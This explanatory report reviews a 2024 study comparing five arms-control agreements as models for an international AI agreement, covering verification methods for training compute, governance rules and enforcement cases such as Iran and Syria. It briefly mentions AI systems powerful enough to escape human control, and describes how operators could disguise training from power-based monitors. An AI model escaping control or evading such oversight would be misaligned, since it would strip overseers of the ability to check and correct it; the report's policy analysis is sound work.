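# Lessons from international security agreements for governing dual-use AI

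## The 2024 study and the five agreements it compares

In an international security agreement, states accept limits on weapons, or on the materials and equipment used to make them, on the understanding that other states will do the same. Governments have made such agreements about nuclear energy, chemicals, biology and the arms trade. In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied five existing agreements to help work out whether governments could make one about artificial intelligence (AI) and what it would have to contain.

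The paper came out on 4 September 2024. Akash Wasil, its first author, listed affiliations with Georgetown University and the ERA AI Fellowship at Cambridge. His coauthors were Peter Barnett, Michael Gerovitch, Roman Hauksson, Tom Reed and Jack William Miller. Ten months earlier, at a summit in Britain, more than twenty states, including the United States and China, had signed the Bletchley Declaration. In it, they acknowledged risks from deliberate misuse of advanced AI and from systems that fail to do what their makers intended, and called many of these risks "inherently international in nature".

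Cooperation since then had mostly meant defining the risks, writing voluntary standards and setting up national AI safety institutes to test models. Researchers had sketched bolder schemes. In one, a single international project would carry out certain kinds of advanced AI development. In another, an international body would set standards, look for unauthorised development and certify each country's regulators. The six authors ask what the designers of a future agreement or institution could learn from existing ones, without arguing for a particular scheme.

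### Dual use, and what there is to limit in AI

A dual-use technology has both civilian uses and military or otherwise dangerous ones. Uranium is the standard nuclear example. The centrifuges that enrich it to a few per cent for a power station can also enrich it to the roughly 90 per cent suitable for a bomb if the operator keeps feeding the product back in. Chlorine is also dual-use, since waterworks disinfect with it and armies used it as a poison gas in the First World War. Because no one can ban chlorine, the Chemical Weapons Convention treats a toxic chemical as a weapon when someone intends to use it as one.

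*Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) gives the example of a state that instructs an advanced AI system to develop new biological weapons or cyberweapons. A model that can help plan experiments for a vaccine may also be able to help plan work on a pathogen. Wasil cites the 2023 testimony of Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that within two to three years AI could greatly expand the threat of large-scale biological attacks. Wasil also writes of systems powerful enough to escape human control, a danger that the label "dual-use" does not cover because it can arise even if no one wants a weapon.

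A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. Developers produce the weights in a training run, a long computation that adjusts the numbers until the model does well on the data or tasks they give it. The processing power for this, known as compute, comes from specialised chips, which companies install by the thousand in data centres that need a lot of electricity and cooling. A training run is usually measured by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, put the most powerful systems of that year at about 10²⁵ FLOP. A chip that does 10¹⁵ operations a second would need more than 300 years for that many, while ten thousand such chips, working together with no losses, would need about twelve days. Chips and data centres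 are of interest as things to regulate because training on this scale takes a great deal of hardware in one place or in closely linked places, and hardware is easier to find than ideas. Weights are harder to control because anyone who obtains the file can copy it. An agreement could set a ceiling on the FLOP in a training run, require a licence for large runs, or cap the capacity of a data centre. States might want such limits because a race to be first leaves little time to develop and test safeguards. A state that slowed down alone would fall behind, so each would want to know that its rivals were keeping to the same limits.

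### Four questions put to five agreements

For each agreement, the study examines its purpose, the powers of the responsible body, how members govern that body, and what happened when a member broke the rules or was suspected of doing so. The cases of actual or suspected violations are Iran's secret nuclear programme, Russia's refusal of inspections under New START, Syria's use of chemical weapons, Russia's conduct inside the Wassenaar Arrangement, and the Soviet Union's hidden biological weapons programme. The study then presents a set of lessons in prose.

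The authors chose the five agreements because they concern dual-use technologies, and AI is one too. They did not draw a sample, and they do not score or rank the agreements or have a measure of success that would let them. This kind of study can show what has gone wrong in such agreements and suggest remedies, but it can't show how much any one feature contributed to an agreement's success, because the five differ in too many ways.

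As of December 2026 the five stand as follows.

| Agreement | Began | What it limits | Members | Inspectorate | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | 1957 | Use of civilian nuclear technology for weapons | 182 | Yes | Yes |
| START treaties | 1994 (START I), 2011 (New START) | US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | 2 | None of its own; each side inspected the other | No; New START expired on 5 February 2026 |
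| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1997 | All chemical weapons (a ban) | 193 | Yes, the OPCW | Yes |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Exports of conventional arms and dual-use goods | 42 | No | Operating, but voluntary |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1975 | All biological and toxin weapons (a ban) | 187 (in 2024) | No | Yes |

The IAEA is the oldest of the five and the one people most often propose copying for AI. Its statute took effect on 29 July 1957, after eighteen states had ratified it, and gave the agency two tasks: to promote the peaceful use of nuclear energy and to limit its military use. In practice, much of its work is verifying that states comply with the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in which most of the world's countries have promised not to acquire such weapons. The study lists 178 IAEA members. The IAEA's *List of Member States* (2024) lists 180 as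 of November 2024, and the IAEA's *States' Participation in Major Agreements* (2026), in its version of 24 November, marks 13 of 195 states as non-members, which leaves 182. North Korea, which joined in 1974 and withdrew in 1994, is among the 13.

The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaties (START) are a series of treaties between Washington and Moscow on the nuclear weapons they aim at each other. START I came into force in 1994, but START II never did because the two governments disagreed over it. A third treaty, SORT, followed in 2003, and New START replaced it in 2011. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads, 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers whether deployed or not, according to NTD's *US–Russia New START Treaty Expires, Ending Binding Limits on Strategic Nuclear Arms* (2026).

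The 2024 study noted that New START would expire in 2026 unless the two sides negotiated, and it did expire. *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (Liang, 2026) reports that no legally binding limit on the two countries' strategic weapons remains. Unlike the other four agreements, the START treaties limited a technology that was hardly dual-use, since a nuclear warhead has no civilian use. Their value as a precedent for AI therefore comes chiefly from the way two rivals managed to inspect each other.

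The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons and obliges them to destroy any they have. It allows the use of chemicals in medicine, research and industry. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, came into being with it in 1997, and its designers modelled it on the IAEA. According to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a briefing for a student simulation of the United Nations, OPCW inspectors both oversee the destruction of old weapons and visit ordinary chemical plants. The plant visits are the closer parallel for AI, since data centres are also mostly private businesses doing lawful work. The OPCW says it has 193 member states, the same number as in the study.

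The Wassenaar Arrangement is a looser agreement. It began in 1996 as the successor to CoCom, the stricter Cold War export control committee, which had closed two years earlier. The participating states agree on two lists, one of munitions and one of dual-use goods such as lasers and radio equipment, and tell one another about certain sales and refusals. Each state decides for itself how to apply the lists, and there are no inspections. The head of the secretariat counted 42 participating states, up from 33 at the founding (Wassenaar Arrangement, 2026).

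The study gives a gloomy account of Wassenaar, in which Russia blocks changes to the lists and the consensus rule prevents the other members from removing Russia. But the arrangement still functions, and "slow" may be a fairer description than "deadlocked". Wassenaar Arrangement (2025), the chair's statement after that year's plenary, set the next regular meeting for December 2026. SIPRI, the Stockholm institute that follows the arms trade, found that the export control regimes, including Wassenaar, were still making incremental updates to their lists despite the war in Ukraine.

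The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and took effect on 26 March 1975. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only the use of biological weapons in war. The convention also banned their development and storage, and was the first multilateral treaty to outlaw an entire class of weapons of mass destruction. It has no inspectors and no organisation like the OPCW. Members are supposed to report every year on their laboratories, biodefence programmes and disease outbreaks, and a support unit with three full-time staff handles the paperwork. Wasil and colleagues count 187 parties and four more states that have signed but not ratified.

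The five agreements differ in kind. One is an agency, one a series of treaties between two enemies, one a ban with inspectors, one a ban without them, and one a club of exporting countries. This variety is useful to the study, especially in the two bans. The chemical and biological weapons conventions have much the same aim and nearly the same membership, and the most obvious difference between them is that only the chemical convention has inspectors. This is about as close as the study comes to a controlled comparison, but the two differ in many other ways. For example, a dangerous microbe can be grown from a very small sample, while a chemical arsenal takes tonnes of material.

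### Six lessons, five of them in the summary

The authors draw six lessons from the case studies. An agreement needs verification, meaning ways for members to check whether the others are complying. Its governing bodies have to distribute power between the technically advanced states and the rest. It has to balance the transparency that verification requires against commercial and state secrets. It must adapt as the technology changes. Benefit-sharing, or help with peaceful uses, gives states a reason to join and stay. Finally, enforcement against a member found in violation is hard and often depends on bodies outside the agreement.

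The executive summary lists only the first five of the six lessons and leaves out the one on enforcement. This may be an editing mistake, since enforcement appears in the abstract and is discussed at the end of the paper. But it is the least encouraging of the six lessons for anyone who hopes to build an agency for AI, so readers who stop at the summary will get a more optimistic picture than the paper's case studies support.

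The study also supports some lessons with more evidence than others. For verification, it contrasts the two bans and cites the Soviet programme that went unexposed until defectors described it. It covers benefit-sharing in three sentences, with the IAEA and the OPCW as examples. These examples show that both bodies offer help with peaceful uses, but the study has no case showing whether any state joined or stayed because of that help.

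Wasil's August 2024 paper on verification, written with colleagues including three of the study's coauthors, examines the first lesson in detail. It describes ten ways to detect a forbidden training run or data centre, from satellite images to chips that report their own location. In November 2024, Wasil applied the case studies to the popular idea of an "IAEA for AI" in the online magazine Lawfare. He concluded that such an agency could provide inspections and information that governments trust, but that the major powers would still decide whether to act on the findings.

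## How violations are detected, and what could be checked for AI

Verification requires inspectors to confirm that what a state has declared is true, and someone to find what it left out. The nuclear, missile and chemical agreements have well-developed procedures for checking declarations. To find omissions, governments have depended much more on satellites, defectors and the state's political opponents.

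### Counting uranium and missiles

IAEA safeguards resemble a financial audit. Each state gives the agency an account of its nuclear material and a description of every plant that handles it. According to the IAEA's safeguards glossary, the first description of a new plant is due as soon as the government decides to build it. Inspectors visit the plant, compare its books with the state's reports, and count or measure the material. Between visits, they rely on cameras and numbered seals, which are easy to break but hard to replace without leaving a trace. If serious doubts remain, the agency can ask for a special inspection, which can include undeclared sites. It asked North Korea for one in 1993, and North Korea refused.

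The agency tries to detect when a "significant quantity" of material is missing, rather than follow every gram. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for material lost in processing. For plutonium this is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium it is an amount containing 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that matters for a weapon. Inspectors also have to notice in time that material is missing. The agency estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in seven to ten days but would need three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium, so inspectors have to check the plutonium more often. The glossary also lists ways of deceiving inspectors, such as falsifying records, replacing real fuel assemblies with dummies, or borrowing material from another plant until the inspectors leave.

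An AI agreement would need a threshold comparable to the 8 kg, and a ceiling on training FLOP is the obvious candidate. The 8 kg figure rests on the physics of a bomb, which doesn't change, but a FLOP ceiling would have to be revised repeatedly because developers keep finding ways to get a better model from the same amount of computation.

The agency applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, but according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, its conclusions about the five recognised nuclear powers covered only selected facilities. The five include the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, so an AI agency that copied nuclear practice would inspect them most lightly.

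Cameras and seals also can't detect violations at a plant the IAEA doesn't know about. The agency studies satellite images, but it was an Iranian opposition group that exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002.

The START treaties dealt with objects that are easier to find. Missile silos, submarines and bombers are large enough for satellites to count. Each side gave the other data on its forces and promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. Satellites cannot count the warheads inside a missile, so New START also allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year. According to Wasil and colleagues' paper on verification, inspectors could confirm the number of warheads on a deployed missile, count the nuclear weapons on a bomber, or check the other side's claim to have dismantled a weapon.

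START I went further by having inspectors from the other country continuously monitor certain facilities and examine every vehicle and container big enough to hold an item that the treaty limited. New START dropped this, perhaps because it was expensive and the two governments had come to trust each other more. That trust did not last, and inspections under New START stopped well before the treaty expired.

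### The chemical inspection that nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents such as sarin and other substances with almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 contains chemicals with some peaceful uses, such as thiodiglycol, which is used to make both inks and mustard gas. Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was used as a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Inspectors visit plants that make or use these chemicals, and the visits are longer and more thorough where the risk is higher. They tour the site, agree an inspection plan, examine the equipment and review the records. The OPCW can also send samples to a network of independent laboratories, according to UNIDIR (2026).

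Chlorine is on none of the three schedules, so routine inspectors do not count it. Sputnik's *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026), a Russian state media report, describes the OPCW's concern over allegations that Sudan secretly stockpiled chlorine weapons and tested chlorine bombs.

Under the convention, any member with suspicions of this kind can demand a challenge inspection at short notice, and the suspected state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council has twelve hours to stop the inspection, which requires a three-quarters majority, or 31 votes. The suspected state would therefore need enough allies to pass a decision, whereas in many international bodies it would need only enough to block one.

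According to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), no member had requested a challenge inspection, or a formal investigation of alleged use, since the convention took effect in 1997. Wasil and colleagues list the power to conduct challenge inspections among those that have "played crucial roles" in making agreements effective, but it is hard to see how an unused power could have done so.

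This still appeared to be true in late November 2026. Members have instead asked for clarification, a milder step in the same article of the convention. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom did so in March 2026, and Russia replied eight days later, as OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026) records. Some members have also asked for clarification about Sudan.

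The power to demand an inspection can deter violations even if it is never used. A government that knows inspectors could arrive within days may decide not to build anything worth finding, and outsiders would never see the evidence. But the power did not deter Syria. SIPRI notes that OPCW investigations proved Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014, after joining the convention. There were violations to inspect, so the lack of requests must have another explanation. A government that demands an inspection may have to reveal some of its intelligence, will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing, and may face a demand in return. In April 2018, a US-led coalition bombed Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack on Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the coalition should have requested a challenge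 inspection instead.

The OPCW has managed with improvised missions in Syria, Ukraine, Malaysia and elsewhere. It also continues to train for a challenge inspection, but by the end of May 2025, 51 of its members had still not named the points of entry that an inspection team should use.

Syria also shows how much an inspectorate can miss. The government declared a chemical weapons programme in 2013, and by 2016 the OPCW was thought to have overseen the end of it. The rest started to appear only after a change of government. In January 2026, inspectors visited a military base that held undeclared items and found 14 large storage containers (OPCW, 2026). The new authorities had supplied the information inspectors needed to travel there safely. AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that a visit in May turned up dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs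 and rockets. Their destruction may now have to pause for lack of money. *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) reports that the OPCW is missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because the United States has not paid.

### Biopreparat and the 2001 protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention relies on annual reports, which its members have been expected to submit since 1987, and nobody visits to check whether they are accurate.

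The Soviet Union, one of the three governments responsible for looking after the treaty, broke it on an enormous scale. Its secret programme, Biopreparat, ran from 1973 to 1991. According to Wasil and colleagues, it employed over 50,000 people, stockpiled anthrax and smallpox, and prepared some of its agents for delivery by intercontinental missile. Western intelligence agencies learned how big it was from two defectors, Vladimir Pasechnik, who reached Britain in 1989, and Ken Alibek, who reached the United States in 1992.

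Wasil and colleagues blame the failure to detect Biopreparat on the lack of verification. They are probably right, since inspectors would have made such a programme harder to run and more likely to be discovered. But inspections would not have guaranteed discovery. Iran and Syria both hid things from inspectors, and a factory that grows bacteria for vaccines looks a lot like one that grows them for weapons.

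Members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add inspections to the treaty. In 1991 they set up a group of experts, known as VEREX, to study what might work. Later negotiations produced a draft protocol that would have required states to declare certain laboratories and plants and accept visits to them. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, and the effort collapsed.

Wasil and colleagues give two different reasons for the rejection. In their case study, they write that Washington thought the protocol would not catch cheats, and they quote the US ambassador, Donald Mahley, who objected that a state could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". In their summary and lessons, they write instead that Washington was worried about proprietary information. Both reasons were part of the American position. Mahley told the negotiators in July 2001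 that the draft would not improve their ability to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

The objection about cheats was more fundamental, because better protection for trade secrets would have addressed the worry about business information but not the problem of undeclared laboratories. The two objections also reinforced each other, since inspections would have put honest companies' secrets at risk while missing weapons work that a cheat kept elsewhere.

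Wasil and colleagues conclude that agreements have to balance transparency against privacy. But the 2001 case suggests that an inspection can intrude a good deal on privacy and still detect very little. An inspector who read an AI company's code might learn valuable research secrets without finding out about a second data centre that the state had not declared. The risk is greatest with model weights, because an inspector who could copy them would be a security threat. Wasil and colleagues suggest limiting what inspectors can see, so that inspectors could confirm that no forbidden training run was under way without learning exactly what the chips were doing. They also expect governments to accept more intrusion if they come to see AI as more dangerous.

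### Ten methods for AI

Wasil and colleagues collected ten verification methods from the literature and informal interviews, and sorted them by whose cooperation each one needs. Five work from outside the suspected country, three need its permission, and two need chipmakers to build something into the hardware. The count of ten is a little arbitrary, since a chart at the end of their paper lists twelve by adding national intelligence services and splitting chip-based reporting in two.

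| Group | Method | Precedent | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| From outside | Satellite and heat images | IAEA use of satellite images | Concealed or disguised sites |
| From outside | Whistleblowers | Rewards from the US financial regulator | Violations known only to loyal or frightened staff |
| From outside | Energy monitoring | Economists' checks on China's growth figures | What the electricity is for |
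| From outside | Customs data | US checks on exported arms | Smuggled or home-made chips |
| From outside | Financial intelligence | Banks' reports of suspicious payments | Purchases in someone else's name |
| With access | Data centre inspections | New START inspections, IAEA seals | Undeclared sites, false logs |
| With access | Chip factory inspections | OPCW plant inspections | Undeclared production |
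| With access | Inspections of AI developers | IAEA inspections | Software that staff hide or change |
| Built into chips | Location tracking | IAEA tracking of nuclear material | Older chips, tampering |
| Built into chips | Chip-based reporting | Nvidia's limits on cryptocurrency mining | Older chips, tampering |

Only half of these precedents come from arms control, and the rest come from financial regulation, export licensing, economics and a graphics card. Of the methods that observe a site from outside, only satellites have a real record of use under treaties. They suit AI fairly well because a big data centre gives off a lot of heat.

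Biopreparat's defectors were insiders, so they offer some precedent for relying on whistleblowers to detect violations too. But sixteen years passed before the first of them defected, and an AI agreement would need warnings much sooner.

Customs data have already been unreliable at least once. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. That is about 5,000 chips, assuming a price of $30,000 each. The largest training runs use many more, but these chips came from one network in eight months.

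Inspections would give much better evidence than any of the outside methods. Inspectors could check the serial numbers of chips against a declared list, much as New START inspectors counted warheads, and look for signs of tampering. They could also stay permanently, as at the START I facilities, or come at short notice, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. But counting chips does not show how they have been used. For that, inspectors would need activity logs that the operator couldn't alter, so inspections would work much better if chipmakers had agreed to build such logs in.

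The hardware methods are the least mature. The closest precedent for chip-based reporting is a line of Nvidia graphics cards designed to detect mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and slow it down. Miners had found ways around the restriction by 2022. Governments would also have to decide what to do about the many advanced chips already in use without such features. Later designs, such as those in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), also include external monitoring devices that attach to existing chips.

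Wasil and colleagues accept that every method will miss some violations, and hope that combining several would catch what any one misses. This works only if the methods miss different violations. A country that makes its own advanced chips could avoid customs checks, leave little trace in foreign banks and ignore the rules on chip design, all at once.

### What the power bill shows

Energy monitoring is the easiest of the ten methods to quantify. A hypothetical data centre with a 100 MW power supply could run about 71,000 chips if each drew 1.4 kW, including its share of the power for cooling and other equipment. If each chip did 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the site would do about 2.9×10¹⁹ a second and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 40 days. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above that size.

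The same arithmetic gives an upper limit on how much computation the site could have done with the electricity it used. A 10²⁶ FLOP run that takes forty days at 100 MW uses 96 GWh. If the site has used only a tenth of that, it cannot have done such a run on these assumptions.

The assumptions go out of date quickly, though. Nvidia's newest 72-chip rack draws 190 to 230 kW, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), or roughly 2.6 to 3.2 kW a chip. The site could hold fewer than 40,000 of these chips, but each does more computation per unit of electricity, so an inspector using the old figures would set the limit too low.

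Operators can also change how much energy each operation takes. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) took measurements on an older Nvidia chip, the A100, and calculated that in the worst case a power reading alone could not rule out hidden work larger than the machine's entire declared capacity. With the strictest extra checks, which included rerunning the declared work, the hidden work they could not rule out fell to about 6 per cent of that capacity.

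Even a reliable limit on the size of a run doesn't show what the run is for. The invented site would draw much the same power for 40 days if it were simulating the climate instead of training a model, and a busy chatbot service might have a similar monthly power bill. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) made this objection in April and added that nobody had published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use.

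A chip's power use rises and falls many times a second in a pattern that depends on the work, which can't be seen in a monthly total. Gargiulo and Kulp tested whether this pattern can identify the work in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (September 2026). They clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings, using 17 AI models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their software distinguished between training a model, running a finished one and non-AI computing with 97 per cent accuracy, on models that were new to it. Training was recognisable mainly by the periodic dips in power use when the chip stops to update the model's weights.

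The two researchers also tried to disguise training as ordinary use. Their detector still caught most of the disguised training, though less reliably in the hardest case, and the disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

The probe took ten million readings a second from a cable on one chip. Unlike someone reading a power bill, an auditor using it would need to get inside the data centre and probably stay there. In practice the method would be part of an inspection, and a state that refused inspectors would refuse the probe as well.

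A meter on a whole site's supply would be less intrusive. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found that a meter taking just two readings a second could detect this rhythm. It caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with false alarms 1 per cent of the time. But it was tested only on simulated data, and other computing jobs with a similar rhythm also set it off. An alarm would be a good reason to send inspectors, but it wouldn't prove a violation.

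## Who decides, what follows a violation, and why states stay

Inspectors and sensors only produce evidence. Governments then have to decide whether it proves a violation and how to respond, and the five agreements have very different rules for this.

### Seats, majorities and consensus

The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members. Thirteen seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology. The General Conference, which includes every member state, elects the other 22 members for two-year terms and tries to balance the regions. The 41 seats on the OPCW's Executive Council are divided among the regions, and some of each region's seats are reserved for the countries with the most advanced chemical industries. Most of the Council's decisions need a two-thirds majority.

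Wasil and colleagues conclude that agreements tend to give technically advanced states extra power while keeping places for everyone else. On the IAEA board and the OPCW council, that extra power is a seat without a veto. Russia and China voted against a resolution on Iran at the IAEA board in September 2026, but it passed 23 to 3. Russia lost its seat on the OPCW council when it stood for re-election.

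Consensus gives a single reluctant member much more power. Under New START, disputes went to a commission of American and Russian officials, which could make decisions only when both sides agreed. A similar commission had settled disagreements under START I, but the New START commission did not meet after October 2021.

The Wassenaar Arrangement makes every decision by consensus, including adding items to its control lists and choosing a chair. Since invading Ukraine, Russia has used this rule to hold up changes to the lists. Other members have responded by setting controls outside the arrangement, as the United States and its allies did against Russia in 2022. In September 2024, the United States imposed its own controls on quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment, exempting exports to countries with equivalent rules. This gets the controls in place, but it leaves exporters with differing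 national lists, which Wassenaar was supposed to prevent.

Wasil and colleagues warn that consensus can cause gridlock, and the experience of Wassenaar supports this. They also suggest that two-party agreements such as START can avoid gridlock, but New START is poor evidence for that because one party stopped the commission's work by staying away.

### Iran, twice before the Security Council

Neither the IAEA nor the OPCW can impose trade sanctions or use force. At the IAEA, inspectors' findings go to its board, which votes on whether a state has broken its obligations and can report it to the United Nations Security Council. The Council can order sanctions or military action unless one of its five permanent members (the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France) vetoes the decision. Each country then has to apply any sanctions through its own laws.

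Iran has gone through this procedure twice. After an opposition group exposed its secret programme in 2002, inspectors confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations, and the board reported it to the Council in 2006. According to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the Council ordered Iran to stop certain nuclear work and passed a series of sanctions resolutions when Iran did not comply.

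Wasil credits the sanctions with starting the negotiations that led to the 2015 nuclear deal. Iran accepted limits on its programme and extensive inspections, and in return other governments lifted sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018, arguing that the deal was too weak and ignored Iran's missiles and its part in regional conflicts. IAEA reports confirmed that Iran kept to the limits at first, but Iran began to abandon them as American sanctions tightened. In February 2021 it stopped giving the agency early notice of new plants and ended the wider access it had given inspectors.

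The second case began on 12 June 2025, when the board found that Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material at several sites. On the same day, Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, and the United States joined on 22 June. By the end of the month, the agency had decided to withdraw all its inspectors for safety reasons.

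According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a June report to its board, Iran agreed in Cairo in September 2025 to a procedure for resuming inspections, then cancelled it ten weeks later. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026. Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent when the bombing began in 2025, and the agency does not know where that uranium is now. It contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the 25 kg that the agency counts as a significant quantity.

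A memorandum between the American and Iranian presidents seemed likely to bring inspectors back. *IAEA chief confirms inspections of Iran nuclear sites* (Yamaguchi and Gambrell, 2026) reports that the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told reporters in June that inspections were "going to happen". A day earlier, Iran's foreign ministry had said that inspectors were not scheduled to visit the bombed sites.

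On 9 September the board reported Iran to the Security Council again. The four governments that proposed this said the agency's statute required it after the 2025 finding, according to their statement in the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). The board had waited more than a year to give Iran time to cooperate. New sanctions were unlikely because Russia and China could veto them, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). In October Grossi went to the Council with his request for access, as Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports.

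Little had changed by the end of November. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. The agency still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). On 29 November, Iran's nuclear chief ruled out inspections of sites under threat or attack while the agency refused to condemn the strikes, according to the state broadcaster (PressTV, *Iran's nuclear chief*, 2026).

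The procedure was the same in 2006 and 2026, but Russia and China let the first set of sanctions through and opposed action the second time. This strongly supports the paper's view that enforcement depends on powers outside the agency.

The strikes raise a problem that the 2024 study did not consider. Bombing is about the most forceful enforcement possible, and it left the inspectors knowing much less than before. It may also make other states reluctant to declare their sites, since a list prepared for inspectors could help an enemy choose targets. A government that had to declare its largest data centres under an AI agreement would probably have the same worry.

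### A veto that restores sanctions

The 2015 Iran deal included a way around the Security Council veto, known as snapback, which Wasil and colleagues don't discuss. If a party to the deal complained of a serious violation, the Council would vote on whether to *continue* Iran's relief from sanctions, and the old sanctions would return unless the resolution passed. A permanent member could therefore restore sanctions by vetoing the relief, and Iran's friends could not use their vetoes to stop it.

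Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of sanctions on Iran in August 2025. Axios' *UN Security Council moves to impose "snapback" sanctions on Iran* (2025) describes the vote on 19 September, in which Britain, France and the United States voted against continuing the sanctions relief. Russia voted to keep the relief and, according to the United Nations' *10,001st Meeting*, rejected the European attempt to trigger snapback. The sanctions were due to return eight days after the vote.

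Russia and China have maintained since then that the sanctions expired. A Security Council committee is supposed to oversee the sanctions, but Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) notes that it needs consensus to agree its reports. The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026) found in September that the committee had neither a chair nor a panel of experts. Snapback got around the veto when the Council decided on sanctions, but Russia and China could still obstruct their implementation. A similar mechanism for AI would also need to prevent a single objector from disabling the oversight committee.

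### Syria and the limits of suspension

The OPCW has some penalties of its own. Its members can suspend a state's rights, recommend collective measures such as sanctions, or take a serious case to the Security Council. Wasil and colleagues describe these powers in their case study but slightly understate them in their lessons, where they write that the IAEA and the OPCW can only report violations to the Council.

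Even so, the OPCW's own penalties achieved little in Syria. Members suspended Syria's rights and privileges in April 2021 over its chemical attacks. Russia shielded Syria from stronger measures in the Security Council. President Bashar al-Assad's government never gave a full account of its weapons. Inspectors found the undeclared containers and munitions in 2026 because rebels had overthrown Assad in December 2024 and the new authorities were willing to help.

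This supports the lesson on enforcement, since the change came from a civil war rather than from anything the OPCW did. But it is also a reason to keep an inspectorate going through years of obstruction. When Syria's politics changed, trained inspectors were available to go in and had a long record of unanswered questions to work from.

Punishing a permanent member of the Council is even harder. The United States concluded in 2024 that Russian forces had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, and imposed sanctions. The OPCW described the evidence presented to it at the time as "insufficiently substantiated" and did not open an official investigation.

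### New START without inspectors

The START treaties had no council that a wronged party could appeal to. If one side stopped cooperating, the other could complain, retaliate or leave. Inspections under New START paused during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine, and stopped sending data about its forces. In response, the United States withheld its own data and revoked Russian inspectors' visas.

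Yet both governments said they would keep to the limits on weapons, and they seem largely to have done so. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* cites American assessments that Russia did not engage in large-scale activity above the limits, although it may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. The United States based this judgement on national technical means, the satellites and other methods a state can use to monitor another from outside.

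This shows that one kind of verification can partly substitute for another when the objects are as large as missile silos and submarines, so it is consistent with the claim that verification is essential. Both countries had also planned their forces around the limits, so neither was in a hurry to break them. An AI agreement could rely much less on such substitution, because a satellite can find a large data centre but can't see what it is computing.

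Russia offered in September 2025 to observe the limits for another year, without verification. President Trump thought it sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied, and the treaty lapsed in February 2026 with no successor. Liang reports that a few days later Russia's foreign minister told parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. The United States wants a new treaty that also covers Russia's shorter-range weapons and China's growing arsenal, but China refuses to take part.

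The Federation estimates that the two arsenals could nearly double if both countries loaded every missile and bomber to capacity. But reloading America's submarines would take many months, and putting missiles back into 50 empty silos would probably take several years. Each side would therefore have some warning that the other was breaking out of the old limits.

### Why states stay, and who would work there

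The IAEA helps its members use nuclear technology for peaceful purposes, such as power and radiotherapy for cancer. It also runs an emergency centre through which countries can ask for help after an accident. The OPCW trains chemists in safety and teaches first responders how to deal with a chemical attack. Wasil and colleagues argue that such benefits give states a reason to join and remain, and that an AI body could likewise support beneficial research.

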